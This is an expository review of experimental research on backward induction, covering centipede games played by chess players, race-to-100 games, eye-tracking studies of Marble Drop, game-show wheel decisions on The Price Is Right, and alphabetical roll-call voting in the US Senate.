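Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play a six-node game once. The pots start at $4 and $1 and double with each pass, so if both players always pass, the first mover gets $256 and the second $64. The amounts are ten times those in the Caltech experiment, but the proportions are the same, so a selfish player still gains by passing if the opponent has more than a one-in-seven chance of passing next. Students nearly always pass at the first node, but 69% of the chess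 players who moved first stopped there, including all the grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

Levitt and colleagues ran the same game with 206 players at two American tournaments in 2008, and only 3.9% of first movers stopped at the first node. The table compares the studies by the first mover's chess title. The Spanish figures come from *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page that uses Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data from tournaments in Benasque, León and Sestao.

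| First mover | Stopped at node 1, Spain | Stopped at node 1, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| International Masters | 22 of 29 | 0 of 12 |
| Other masters | 11 of 15 | 2 of 32 |
| Everyone else | Just over 60% of 141 | 2 of 42 |

About 45% of the American games reached node 5, and first movers who passed at node 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have earned by stopping. Passing was more profitable than stopping at every node except the last, where 7 of the 19 second movers who got a turn still passed, giving up $64 each.

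Stopping may not have been the most profitable choice in Spain either. In 11 games, an International Master or a Federation Master (one rank lower) passed at node 1. In eight of them, the second mover took the money, leaving the first mover $2. In the other three, the second mover passed and the first mover then took $16. First movers who passed therefore averaged $5.82, more than the $4 from stopping, though 11 games are too few to be sure that passing was better.

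Palacios-Huerta and Volij also had chess players and college students play ten rounds in a laboratory. According to the working-paper version of *Field Centipedes*, chess players who faced each other quickly converged on stopping at the first node, while students who faced each other did not. When students played against chess players, games ended at the first node ten times as often as when students played each other. Futility Closet (2013), a blog, gives the rate for pairs of students as 3%, which would put the rate for mixed pairs at about 30%. Chess players stopped less often against students than against other chess players.

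Palacios-Huerta and Volij conclude that play depends on a person's rationality and on how rational she thinks her opponent is, not on altruism. The mixed pairs are good evidence that the opponent matters, since facing a chess player doesn't make students better at reasoning. But students may also have expected chess players to be more competitive, or felt less generous towards them. They could also have learned to stop early over the ten rounds from opponents who did so.

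### Could the American players reason backward?

One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that the American players were worse at backward induction. Levitt and colleagues could check this because the same pairs also played two races to 100 for a prize of $10. In one race, players added a number from 1 to 9 on each turn, so the key numbers were the multiples of 10 and the second mover could force a win. In the other, they added a number from 1 to 10, so the key numbers were 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and the first mover could force a win by starting with 1.

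Levitt and colleagues counted a race as solved at a given key number if one player reached it and then hit every later one. The table shows where this happened, as a share of all pairs. (One pair left before the 1-to-10 race.)

| Moves allowed | First key number | Second key number | Third to seventh | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 57.3% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 12.6% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 66.1% |

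In the 1-to-9 race, more than half of the pairs were on the winning path as early as possible. Very little of this was luck, because a player who reached 10 by chance would still have had to find 20, 30 and the rest. However, a pair needed only one player who knew what to do, and 39% of individual players found the path at their first opportunity.

Players did much worse in the 1-to-10 race, although the method is identical and the arithmetic only slightly harder. About two-thirds of pairs did not solve it until the count reached 78 or 89. Levitt and colleagues suggest that round numbers make the pattern in the 1-to-9 race easy to spot. Someone who sees an opponent land on 60, 70 and 80 can guess the rule without working back from 100, but the pattern in 56, 67 and 78 is less obvious.

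Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at the first node. The 15 passed at 84% of their opportunities. Two reached node 6, and both passed. The 87 players who had not solved either race before the last key number passed almost exactly as often.

The data can't rule out some link between reasoning and stopping. A few of the 15 may have had little chance to make a mistake. Only 4 of the 102 first movers in the whole sample stopped at node 1, so a group of ten would usually include none who did, whatever their ability. But the data do show that people who reason backward very well may still pass, so poor reasoning is not needed to explain what the Americans did.

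### Why did the two groups play so differently?

Differences in chess skill can't explain the conflict between the studies. Levitt and colleagues focused on recruiting highly ranked players, and the gap is very large at every title level. Their weaker players, including 53 with no title and a rating below 2,000, stopped at least as often as the masters.

The American players faced the same partner in all three games, which might have encouraged them to cooperate. But they didn't know in advance that they would play again, and the order of the games was random. Among pairs who played the centipede game before either race, only 1.9% stopped at the first node, so neither practice in the races nor a history with the partner can explain why the others passed.

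Beliefs about the opponent are a more promising explanation. A selfish first mover should stop if they think the opponent has a 10% chance of passing, but pass if they think the chance is 20%. With a threshold this low, two groups with only modestly different expectations could make very different choices. The groups also had different information about their opponents. In Spain, players knew they were facing another chess player. Levitt and colleagues kept opponents anonymous, but think players probably assumed they were facing someone else from the tournament.

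Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, shows that skilled players take an opponent's ability into account even when generosity plays no role. His subjects at Ohio State University took turns removing one to three items from a box of nine, and whoever removed the last item lost. The second mover can always win by answering each move so that the two removals add up to four. Before the game, both players said whether they wanted to move first or second, and the computer followed one player's choice at random.

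Players earned 200 points for winning as the second mover, 500 for winning as the first mover and 50 for losing. A player who knows the solution can guarantee 200 points by moving second, or can move first and hope the opponent makes a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is *q*, moving first earns an average of 500*q* + 50(1 − *q*) points, which exceeds 200 when *q* is above one-third.

Rampal gave 74 subjects twelve rounds of practice, enough to learn the winning strategy, and then mixed them with 80 beginners. The practiced players were significantly more likely to choose the risky first move when they knew their opponent was a beginner. In a second experiment with 13 items, practiced players could watch their opponent play against a computer that never made mistakes, instead of being told how experienced the opponent was. They took the risk more often against people who had lost to the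 computer.

So a player may abandon a solution she knows because she doubts that her opponent knows it. This supports Palacios-Huerta and Volij's reading of their laboratory results, but it doesn't explain the American tournaments, where most players had good reason to think their opponents capable. Beliefs could explain the conflict only if the American players expected more passing than the Spanish players did. Neither team varied what players knew about their opponents at a tournament.

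Levitt and colleagues propose that the American players saw the game as a chance to cooperate. Chess players often agree to a draw late in a tournament when it helps them both, and some reported agreeing before a game to split the prize money 60/40 between winner and loser, which reduced the risk for both. One grandmaster who reached the last node explained that he would stop if the other man were his enemy, "But this man is my friend. I can trust him."

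His remark suggests that he both wished his opponent well and expected the same in return. The seven players who passed at node 6 are better evidence of goodwill, because they could expect nothing in return. Two of them had played both races perfectly, so they are unlikely to have misread the payoffs.

Other studies disagree about how common such goodwill is. In *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (2016), Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola had people play 16 centipede games, including some in which the pot shrinks with each pass. Altruism and dislike of inequality explained very little of the passing, most of which fitted models of error or of limited reasoning about others. Healy found much more generosity, but only in games where the pot grew, which Iriberri and colleagues think exaggerates generosity's importance. The tournament game also had a growing pot, so Healy's evidence is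 more relevant here.

The larger problem with the cooperation theory is that it explains only one of the two results. Spanish tournament players presumably agree to draws too, yet most of them stopped at once. Cooperation could explain both results only if the Americans knew one another better, had stronger customs of sharing, or understood the experiment differently. No one has compared the two groups in these respects, and neither team ran the game at the other's tournaments.

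### Does skill at chess carry over?

Grandmasters did best in the races, but not by much. In the 1-to-9 race, half of them found the winning path at their first opportunity, compared with 39% of all players. In the 1-to-10 race, 20% did, compared with 10%. Only 16 grandmasters played the first race and 25 the second, and those who missed their first chance in the 1-to-9 race did poorly afterward. No students played these races, so the results can't show whether chess players as a group are better at them than other people.

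Players had trouble applying what they learned in one race to the next. Of the pairs who had already played the 1-to-9 race, 29% solved the 1-to-10 race by its second key number, compared with 14% of those who played it first. Experience helped, but most pairs still failed to see that they could solve the second race in the same way. Playing the 1-to-10 race first didn't help in the 1-to-9 race, where results were slightly worse.

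Playing the centipede game first seems to have made players worse at the races. In that order, 6% solved the 1-to-10 race on the first move, compared with 20% when the races came first. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede game put players in a cooperative frame of mind, which made it harder to see the race as a problem to solve backward, but they also mention fatigue as a possible cause.

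Chess expertise made little difference in another game that rewards several steps of reasoning. In *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, Bühren and Frank (2009) asked visitors to a chess news site to choose a number from 0 to 100. The number closest to two-thirds of the average won. No guess above 67 is sensible, since the average can't exceed 100. If everyone realizes this, no guess above 44 is sensible either, and repeating the argument leads to zero.

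The average guess was 32.2, similar to other groups, and the 28 grandmasters averaged slightly more, at 33.0. In the preliminary results, an extra 200 rating points went with a guess only about one lower. Zero, the theoretical solution, would have been a bad choice because the winning number was 21.5, so strong players might have seen that solution and guessed higher to allow for everyone else. If they did, they weren't very good at it, since an extra 333 rating points went with a guess only one closer to the winning number. Players in this game all choose at once, so it tests layered reasoning about other people, not backward induction itself.

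Bühren and Frank cite psychological research that may explain why chess skill is so specific. Excellent players have memorized many patterns, which they use to recognize the moves worth considering. They don't calculate much further ahead than amateurs or consider many more moves. The patterns are useless away from the chessboard, so on this account a grandmaster playing a race to 100 has to discover the method much as anyone else would.

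Some reasoning ability seems to be general. In Grehl and Tutić's experiment, people who did well in races against a perfect computer also tended to do well at the puzzle in which players deduce their own type from what others announce. Chess ratings may be a poor measure of that ability.

### Is the centipede game a test of reasoning?

At the American tournaments, the best and worst players in the races passed equally often in the centipede game. If stopping at the first node counts as the right answer, the game failed to give better reasoners better scores, which a test of reasoning should do. Stopping there would also have cost a first mover about $40 on average.

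A high rate of stopping is no easier to interpret, because players who distrust their opponents may also stop. The Spanish players didn't play a race, so we can't tell how many of those who stopped had solved the game.

Reasoning still has some influence on how people play. Crosetto and Mantovani (2018), in *Representation effects in the centipede game*, presented the payoffs in two ways that made them harder to read, and both moved play further from the equilibrium. Preferences over money should not depend on how the experimenter displays it, so the most likely cause is confusion about the payoffs, although players may also have passed more because they expected their opponents to be confused. Researchers can therefore learn something about reasoning from the centipede game by varying its difficulty while keeping the payoffs fixed, even though they can learn very little from a single decision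 to pass or take.

Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing different games. Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2022), in *Profiling dynamic decision-makers*, used 22 tasks in which a player who reasons backward correctly always wins and one who makes a mistake automatically loses. As in a race game, kindness or doubts about the opponent can't be mistaken for an error.

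## What makes backward induction hard to carry out?

To solve a game backward, a player has to realize that she should start at the end, then follow and compare the branches. She also has to work out what the other player will choose, which may depend on what that player expects her to do later. Finally, she has to draw conclusions from decisions that players may never reach, because the solution often ends the game earlier. A player can fail at any one of these four tasks and still manage the others, and some experiments can partly tell the failures apart.

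### Most people start at the beginning

Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012), in *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind*, tracked the eye movements of 23 psychology students at the University of Groningen as they played a game called Marble Drop. A white marble rolls past three pairs of trapdoors. The first player controls the first and third pairs, and the second player controls the middle one. Opening the left door drops the marble into a bin and ends the game, and opening the right door sends it onward. Each bin holds one marble for each player, in one of four shades (4 is the darkest), and each player wants their own marble to be as dark as possible.

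| Bin | Who can send the marble there | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First player, at the first pair | 3 | 2 |
| B | Second player, at the middle pair | 4 | 3 |
| C | First player, at the last pair | 2 | 1 |
| D | First player, at the last pair | 1 | 4 |

Backward induction takes three comparisons in this game. At the last pair, the first player prefers C to D. The second player can therefore get 3 at B or 1 at C, so she chooses B. The first player gets 4 by sending the marble on and 3 by stopping at A, so he sends it on.

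He could also start from the first move. He sees that B would be best for him and asks whether the second player would stop there. She would rather have D, so he asks whether she could get it. He finds that he would choose C himself, and goes back to B. He reaches the same answer, but he has to remember several possible outcomes instead of the one he needs to remember when working backward.

The students knew that their computer opponent would try to get the most marbles for itself and would take their last choice into account. After 20 practice games they chose correctly about 90% of the time. Meijering and colleagues compared two methods the students might have used, backward induction and forward reasoning with backtracking. They listed the order in which someone using each method would look at the marbles, then counted how many changes it took to turn the students' actual eye movements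 into the predicted ones. Forward reasoning with backtracking fit the eye movements better. During the first two seconds the students mostly looked from earlier bins to later ones, and after that they looked in both directions about equally often.

Meijering and colleagues point out that the students kept looking at the trapdoors, which were the same in every game and so offered no new information. This makes it unlikely that the students were only reading from left to right before they started to think, although a quick first look followed by backward reasoning would produce fairly similar eye movements. Johnson's untrained bargainers, who had to open boxes to see later sums, didn't search backward either.

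People who think aloud give the same impression. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016), in *Exploring cooperation and competition in the Centipede game through verbal protocol analysis*, asked six pairs of people at the University of Leicester to say what they were thinking during ten rounds of a six-node centipede game. Eight of the twelve reasoned at least one step into their partner's choices at some point, and two of those eight reasoned two steps. Only one person followed the argument all the way back to the first node. Many passed at the first node just to get the game going. One player guessed that the partner expected a stop at £6.40 and so considered stopping earlier, at £1.60, but passed after noticing the £25.60 at the end.

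The person who did reason all the way back took the argument as a reason to keep passing. In each of the first eight rounds he passed at the last node, giving up half of a possible £12.80. He expected that if he stopped there, his partner would stop one node earlier next time, and it would "cascade backwards almost". This was a sensible plan because partners stayed together for all ten rounds. He stopped at the last node only in rounds nine and ten, when his partner had little chance to retaliate. Only one of the sixty games ended at the first node, because a player was annoyed with a partner who kept stopping.

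The figure of one in twelve may be too low, because people don't say everything they think and two of the twelve did little more than describe the screen. But the recordings confirm that a player can know the backward-induction argument and still pass, or play the equilibrium without it.

### Seeing the game as a tree

Nearly all the experiments so far gave people a diagram or a simple rule that made the game's structure clear. Outside the laboratory, a player has to work out the structure before reasoning backward.

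The win-or-lose tasks that Grabiszewski and Horenstein designed to exclude kindness come from *Blues and Reds*, a free phone game in which people play puzzles against a computer. *Tree construction and backward induction* (Grabiszewski and Horenstein, 2018) compared 27 pairs of puzzles. One puzzle in each pair showed the game tree. The other had the same moves and results, but players had to work out from a less direct picture which moves led where. Players had only one attempt at each puzzle, and at each of their turns exactly one move kept a win possible.

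Among people who had won the tree version, between 13% and 64% lost the equivalent puzzle without a tree. The simplest pair required one choice between two moves, followed by one reply from the computer. Only 4% lost with the tree, but 21% of the winners then lost without it. Some of these people may have won the first puzzle by luck or slipped in the second, so the losses overstate how many failed to see the structure. Even so, most had just shown that they could solve this small game when the tree was drawn for them. Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2025) later concluded in *Understanding dynamic interactions* that people struggle even more with understanding how choices lead to consequences than with solving the game, and that deeper games make this understanding harder.

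Hiding part of a centipede game's structure can make players stop earlier or later. In *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, Crosetto and Mantovani (2012) showed some subjects in Jena the tree of a twelve-node game. They gave 74 others only a formula, under which whoever stops gets four euros times the node's number and the other player gets one euro times that number. The subjects with the formula passed for longer. Cox and James had tried a similar change in 2012 and found that people stopped earlier.

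Crosetto and Mantovani think the two results differ because the games did. The 2012 game was highly competitive and already complicated, so people who had to calculate later payoffs may have ignored them and taken the payoff available immediately. In the simpler Jena game, people may still have thought about the later nodes but found it harder to reason back from them. If so, a player who finds a game more difficult won't necessarily pass more.

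### Longer trees and wider trees

The amount of calculation depends on the length and shape of the game tree. In a centipede game, only one branch continues after each decision, so a game of *n* rounds has *n* decisions to solve. If both options lead to another decision in every round before the last, there are 2^*n* − 1. With six rounds, the centipede game has 6 decisions and the fully branching game has 63.

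The trees in *Blues and Reds* branch this way, with two to four options at each decision. The player moves in the first, third and fifth rounds, and the computer replies. Grabiszewski and Horenstein collected 44,113 attempts from 6,677 people. The table gives averages across the puzzles of each length.

| Rounds | Number of puzzles | Players who lost | Time before the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
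| 2 | 5 | 4.0% | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5% | 17 seconds |
| 4 | 9 | 27.1% | 28 seconds |
| 5 | 3 | 37.6% | 55 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | 53.1% | 56 seconds |

Players lose more than three times as often with four rounds as with three, although the fourth round only adds a last reply by the computer and the player still makes two moves. In the simplest trees, where every decision has two options, this reply raised losses from 6% to 33%. Adding a fifth round, in which the player moves again, did not raise losses further, and 28% lost. When the player moves last, that move is easy because she only has to pick a winning ending if there is one. When the computer moves last, she has to find a position from which every ending is a win.

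That pattern is tentative, because the error rates are erratic. In one four-round tree with three options at the computer's first reply, 44% of players lost. In a similar tree with four options at that point, only 19% lost. Winning seems to depend a good deal on where the winning endings are in the tree.

Thinking time is a more consistent measure of difficulty than how often people lose. Grabiszewski and Horenstein had 136 pairs of puzzles in which one tree contained the other. People took significantly longer over their first move in the larger tree in 133 of these pairs, but lost significantly more often in only 105. Adding rounds increased thinking time more than adding options did. When a four-round tree was expanded from 16 endings to 32, the time before the first move rose from 22 seconds to 43 if the change was an extra round, and to about 30 if it was giving one existing round four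 options instead of two.

A longer tree usually has more decisions to solve, even when the number of endings is the same, but the extra rounds themselves also seem to slow people down. One of the four-round trees had 29 decisions, and the simplest five-round tree had 31. Both had 32 endings, and a player moving at random would have won either one time in eight. People lost them about equally often, at 30% and 28%, but took 31 seconds over the first move in the four-round tree and 43 in the five-round tree. They seem to have needed the extra time to follow another layer of moves and replies, since there was hardly anything more to compare.

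Players who spent a larger share of their time on the first move won more often. In the simplest four-round tree, the third of players with the smallest share won 18% of the time, the middle third 85%, and the top third 98%. Grabiszewski and Horenstein treat this share as a measure of skill, reasoning that a good player plans the whole game before she moves. They estimate that differences in this skill affect the chance of winning about three times as much as differences between trees do. But the share may partly reflect the outcome, because a player who has already made a mistake may spend a long time on her second move looking for a win that no longer exists.

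### Predicting someone who is predicting you

In *Blues and Reds* and in race games, the opponent wants the player to lose. The second player in Marble Drop is neither an ally nor an enemy, so the first player has to predict the second player's choice from the second player's marbles and from what she expects the first player to do at the last pair of trapdoors. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and intentions theory of mind. Reasoning about what someone else believes about one's own intentions is second-order theory of mind.

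Hedden and Zhang (2002) studied second-order reasoning with a version of the game laid out as a grid of four cells, with payoffs from 1 to 4. Subjects predicted the opponent's move before making their own. Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues report in *I Do Know What You Think I Think* that second-order reasoning appeared in about 25% of games at first and about 65% by the end. Since there were only two moves to predict, random guessing would have been right half the time. The initial rate of 25% therefore suggests that subjects were less confused than mistaken about the opponent, who they assumed wouldn't think about the last decision.

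Hedden and Zhang's practice games may have contributed to this picture, because the second player could choose well in them without considering what the first player would do at the end. Meijering and colleagues gave some of their 95 students practice games of this type. The others practiced on games with one decision, then two, then three, so that they met each layer of reasoning separately. In the 64 test games that followed, students with the stepwise training chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 80% for the rest.

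Asking students to predict the opponent's move helped almost as much. Some had to do this before making their own move during the first half of the test. Over the whole test they chose correctly 88.7% of the time, compared with 81.1% for those who weren't asked. The question added no information about the payoffs and left the number of comparisons unchanged, so some of the students who weren't asked could probably have made the right prediction but didn't think to make one. That group improved with practice, and the gap narrowed in the second half.

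These results suggest that taking the other player's view is difficult in itself, apart from the work of comparing payoffs. Hedden and Zhang found further evidence for this when they checked whether people's choices followed from their own predictions. Mismatches were about as common against an opponent who looked ahead as against one who didn't, so the extra layer of reasoning made it harder to predict the opponent but no harder to act on the prediction.

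Still, predicting an opponent's choice partly involves calculation, so the two are hard to separate completely. Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012) replaced the two payoffs in each cell with a single number that one player wanted to be high and the other wanted to be low. Subjects then chose correctly more than 90% of the time, although they had to look just as many steps ahead. Perhaps they found it easier to imagine an opponent who wanted the exact opposite of what they wanted. But the change also halved the number of payoffs they had to compare. And since the payoffs came in the same order in all the critical games, subjects may simply have learned which answer was right.

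A human opponent gives a player more to interpret than payoffs. Eight of the twelve players Krockow and colleagues recorded treated their partner's response time as a clue to the partner's intentions. One waited five seconds to create a false impression. Experiments with computer opponents leave out such cues, so they probably understate how much players have to infer about an opponent's thinking in ordinary play.

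### Decisions that never come up

In the Marble Drop example, the correct solution ends the game at B, so the first player never chooses between C and D. Yet the solution depends on what he would choose there. Some people might find it strange to think carefully about a decision they will never make.

In short games, people with some practice can reason quite well about decisions that remain hypothetical. In half of the games in the Groningen eye-tracking experiment, the first player should have stopped at once, so neither of the later decisions would come up. The students were right about 90% of the time overall. Even if all their mistakes had been in these games, they would still have solved about 80% of them.

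A surprising move raises a different difficulty, because the player then has to decide what it reveals about the person who made it. The students never faced this problem, because they knew how the computer would choose and each test game stopped after their first decision. The best evidence on surprises comes from Healy's centipede games, but the situation that troubles theorists hardly ever arose in them. Players can also fail without being surprised, since most newcomers to the longer versions of *King of the Hill* failed although nobody moves twice in that game.

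### Children and young adults

Meijering and colleagues write that children begin to develop second-order theory of mind at about six to nine years of age. Children can use it in stories before they can use it in games. By age eight, they correctly answer nearly all questions such as "Where does Mary think that John will look for the chocolate?" But in games with three decisions, like those Flobbe and colleagues (2008) used, children between eight and ten choose only slightly better than chance. With a story, someone asks the child the question, but in a game the child has to come up with it alone and then use the answer to compare payoffs, which may be why prompting helps adults too.

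Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach found that the ability to win the race games they studied improved between the ages of 6 and 23. Winning these games doesn't require a model of the opponent's mind, so something besides theory of mind must also develop with age, whether it is the capacity to calculate or the habit of looking for a method.

Age leaves much of the difficulty unexplained. Even the oldest students in that experiment lost more than half of their races at first, and in Brocas and Carrillo's object-matching game, some very young children did better than some young adults.

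### Is working memory the bottleneck?

Limited working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, could explain much of this evidence. Anyone analyzing a game has to remember what she has concluded about one branch while examining the next. Consistent with this, people take more time and make more mistakes on longer trees. Most people also seem to start from the beginning of the game, which requires remembering more outcomes than backward induction does.

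But memory can't be the main obstacle in short games, because short lessons greatly improve play without giving working memory time to grow. The bargainers whom Johnson and colleagues taught to work backward came within three cents of the equilibrium against a robot. The Groningen students got about 90% correct after a few practice games that built up step by step.

The memory explanation could still hold for the bargainers, who searched backward after their training, because the lessons may have taught them a method that puts less strain on memory. It doesn't fit the students in the eye-tracking experiment, who apparently still reasoned forward and backtracked after practicing step by step. They got about 90% of the games right with this more demanding method, so three decisions must have been within their memory capacity all along.

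Limited memory is an even less likely explanation for failure in race games, because someone who knows the method needs to remember only one key number at a time. Most people fail because they haven't found the method, or don't think to apply it from the start.

Memory may well be the limit in larger trees that no simple rule can shorten. A player facing the six-round puzzle in *Blues and Reds* could see the entire tree, but to solve all of it she had to judge 63 decisions and remember the results. About 47% of players won, far more than the one in eight who would win by moving at random, so many must have worked through a good part of the tree. Grabiszewski and Horenstein didn't measure memory, and the players who lost may have run out of patience rather than forgotten results. The successful lessons don't settle the question, because the people who took them practiced on three-step games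 and then played more games of the same length. To find out where memory becomes the limit, researchers could teach people the method, give them longer and longer trees, and let half of them take notes.

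## Do experience and high stakes correct the errors?

A short lesson in working backward greatly improves play, but few people outside a laboratory get one. Most have to learn by playing or by watching others, though they may also think harder when a lot of money is at stake. Experience can teach people to reason backward, which would help them in new games. It can also teach them how their opponents behave, which helps them choose well against those opponents but may lead them away from the backward-induction answer if their opponents don't play it.

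### A wheel with a $15,000 prize

On the American television show *The Price Is Right*, three contestants take turns at a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 from 5 to 100. Each spins once and then either stops or spins again and adds the two numbers. A total above 100 eliminates the contestant. The highest remaining total wins a place in the final, and tied contestants spin again.

*High-stakes failures of backward induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,071 of these games from 1979 to 2021. By the end of that period, each finalist competed for prizes worth about $30,000, so a place in the final was worth about $15,000 to someone with an even chance of winning. Under the rules since 2008, a total of exactly 100 also earns a bonus averaging $3,250. A second spin has a one in twenty chance of producing that total, so the bonus adds about $163 to the value of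 spinning again.

We solve the game by starting with the last contestant. She wins at once if her first spin beats the best earlier total, and must spin again if it falls short. She has a choice only if she ties. Suppose she ties with one opponent at *t*. Stopping gives her a 50% chance of winning the tiebreak. A second spin wins unless it takes her over 100, so it succeeds (100 − *t*)% of the time. At 50 the chances are equal and the bonus favors spinning, but at 55 a second spin wins only 45% of the time. She should therefore stop at 55 or more.

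Suppose the second contestant is ahead with 60 and stops. The last contestant beats her on the first spin 40% of the time and ties 5% of the time. In the other 55% of cases he spins again and, whatever his first number was, has a 40% chance of beating her and a 5% chance of tying. Counting a tie as half a win, her chance of reaching the final is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.575, or about 34%. If she spins again, she goes over 100 60% of the time, and her chance of reaching the final falls to 26%.

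The first contestant has to allow for both opponents. The table shows the same calculation for each position, assuming that all later contestants choose correctly.

| Contestant | First spin | Chance of winning by stopping | Chance of winning by spinning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last, tied with one opponent | 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | Spin, for the bonus |
| Last, tied with one opponent | 55 | 50.0% | 45.0% | Stop |
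| Second, ahead of the first | 55 | 28.8% | 28.0% | Spin, for the bonus |
| Second, ahead of the first | 60 | 34.1% | 26.3% | Stop |
| First | 60 | 11.8% | 18.7% | Spin |
| First | 65 | 16.3% | 17.9% | Spin |
| First | 70 | 21.6% | 16.8% | Stop |

Most decisions are easy, such as whether to spin again after a 10. Klein Teeselink and colleagues therefore looked separately at hard decisions, those from two steps below the stopping point to one step above it. For the first contestant, these follow first spins of 60 to 75.

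| | First contestant | Second contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices, all decisions | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong choices, hard decisions | 27.1% | 20.5% |
| Hard decisions in which spinning was right | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Hard decisions in which the contestant spun | 23.3% | 39.7% |

Nearly all of the first contestants' mistakes are stopping when they should spin again. The figures imply that more than half of those who got 60 or 65 wrongly stopped. Second contestants make this mistake too, but they also spin again when they should stop.

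### Are contestants trying to beat only the next person?

A first contestant who forgets about the last contestant sees the same problem as a second contestant who is ahead, and so stops at 60. This would explain why so many stop at 60 and 65. Second contestants have only one person left to beat, so they choose correctly even if they consider only the next contestant.

Tenorio and Cason (2002), in *To Spin or Not to Spin?*, had proposed a different explanation, omission bias. Contestants may find it worse to eliminate themselves by spinning than to stop and lose to someone else's spin. Second contestants should feel the same reluctance, but the small sample of games from 1994 and 1995 included few informative choices by them.

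Klein Teeselink and colleagues used their larger sample to compare the explanations by adding each in turn to a quantal response model. With random errors alone, the model overpredicted how often first contestants would spin in hard decisions by 21.7 percentage points. Adding omission bias cut that gap to 10.4 points, but second contestants then spun 11.2 points more often than predicted. A model in which some contestants consider only the next contestant came within 1.4 points for both positions. In that model, limited foresight accounted for 41% of decisions. Adding omission bias to it made no significant difference, although it helped a little under some other assumptions, such as strong risk aversion.

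First contestants might instead stop because they expect their opponents to make mistakes. A rough calculation for a $30,000 final suggests that stopping at 65 is right only if about three in ten second contestants who have already beaten that total will needlessly spin again. Even if all of them did, stopping at 60 would be only about as good as spinning. But outside the hard decisions, second contestants chose wrongly less than 1% of the time.

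An error in judging probabilities is harder to rule out. A total of 65 beats one opponent 40% of the time but beats two only 16% of the time. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, so a first contestant may remember both opponents and still overestimate the chance of beating them. Klein Teeselink and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it. The wheel results are therefore good evidence that contestants underestimate the danger from later players, and somewhat weaker evidence that they fail to look beyond the next one.

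### What forty years of episodes taught contestants

Play improved over the seasons. The table divides the seasons into four periods and shows how often first contestants chose wrongly in the earliest and latest periods, and the estimated share of decisions that reflect limited foresight.

| Seasons | First contestants' wrong choices | Decisions with limited foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 to 1992–93 | 8.2% | 65% |
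| 1993–94 to 2007–08 | – | 49% |
| 2008–09 to 2014–15 | – | 35% |
| 2015–16 to 2020–21 | 5.1% | 18% |

Second contestants' error rate stayed at about 4% throughout. Each contestant decides only once whether to spin again or stop, so any learning must come from watching the show, reading about it or talking to other fans. Someone who has picked up the advice to spin again on 65 will play correctly without knowing how to derive it. The improvement shows that the right answer spread, but not that contestants became better at reasoning backward.

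The large prize may also make careful thought seem more rewarding than it is. With a $30,000 final, stopping at 65 costs a first contestant $393 on average, and stopping at 60 costs $1,189. The most common mistake by second contestants, stopping at 55, costs $55. Studying the game beforehand is even less worthwhile, since only six of several hundred audience members get to play.

Even so, a few hundred dollars is far more than most experiments offer for a correct answer. Tenorio and Cason also ran the game in a laboratory and found that the pattern of mistakes was largely independent of the stakes. Klein Teeselink and colleagues report that results from other experiments are mixed on whether larger payments reduce errors. A large prize does not seem to be enough to correct mistakes that people don't notice.

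### Do senators look ahead?

US senators have much more practice than game-show contestants and have staff to advise them. They vote in alphabetical order during roll calls, which makes each roll call a sequential game.

In a hypothetical vote, senators Adams, Moore and Young all want a bill to pass, but each would rather vote against it because it is unpopular at home. Passage is worth 10 to each senator, voting yes lowers a senator's payoff by 3, and the bill needs two yes votes.

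1. Young votes last, and votes yes only if exactly one of the others has done so. Otherwise the vote would cost 3 and change nothing.
2. If Adams has voted yes, Moore can vote no and leave Young to pass the bill. If Adams has voted no, Moore has to vote yes.
3. Adams therefore votes no. The bill passes anyway, and Adams gets 10 while the others get 7.

Backward induction predicts that early voters will vote against their party and leave later voters to pass the bill. If Adams and Moore supported the party without looking ahead, the bill would already have enough votes, and Young would be the one free to vote no.

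Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild?*, found that senators early in the alphabet were less likely to vote with the majority of their party than those near the end, as backward induction predicts. Alphabetical order is useful for research because a senator's place in it depends on which other surnames happen to be in the Senate, as Spenkuch (2014) explained in an earlier working paper, *Backward Induction in the Wild*. Spenkuch and his coauthors estimated a model of this free riding by early voters and concluded that it was an important part of how senators vote.

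Spenkuch and his coauthors rejected two other explanations for why late voters might side with their party. Late voters might learn from earlier votes that a bill is better than they thought, or someone might buy the last few votes needed.

However, the pattern may not be reliable. Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, found no evidence of it in the Senate from 2013 to early 2023, in the House of Representatives or in three state legislatures. He also found none in a test with more statistical power in the Senate, and he identified several limitations when he replicated the original analysis. He then compared senators' votes on some of the most prominent bills of the past two decades with what their voters wanted. On those bills, no senator cast a deciding vote against the wishes of voters at home, as Moore and Young do in the example. Senators might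 still free ride on less prominent bills, but the Senate no longer offers strong evidence that experienced people reason backward when the stakes are high.

### More players and more money

Experiments with repeated play can show how people's behavior changes with experience. Nagel and Tang's subjects played the two-player centipede game for a hundred rounds without getting close to the equilibrium. Rapoport, Stein and colleagues (2003) added a third player in *Equilibrium play and adaptive learning in a three-person centipede game*.

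A companion article, *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust*, reports that play approached the equilibrium in three-player games with unusually high stakes, many repetitions and changing opponents. Klein Teeselink and colleagues also list the 2003 experiment among those in which play came closer to equilibrium when payments were larger.

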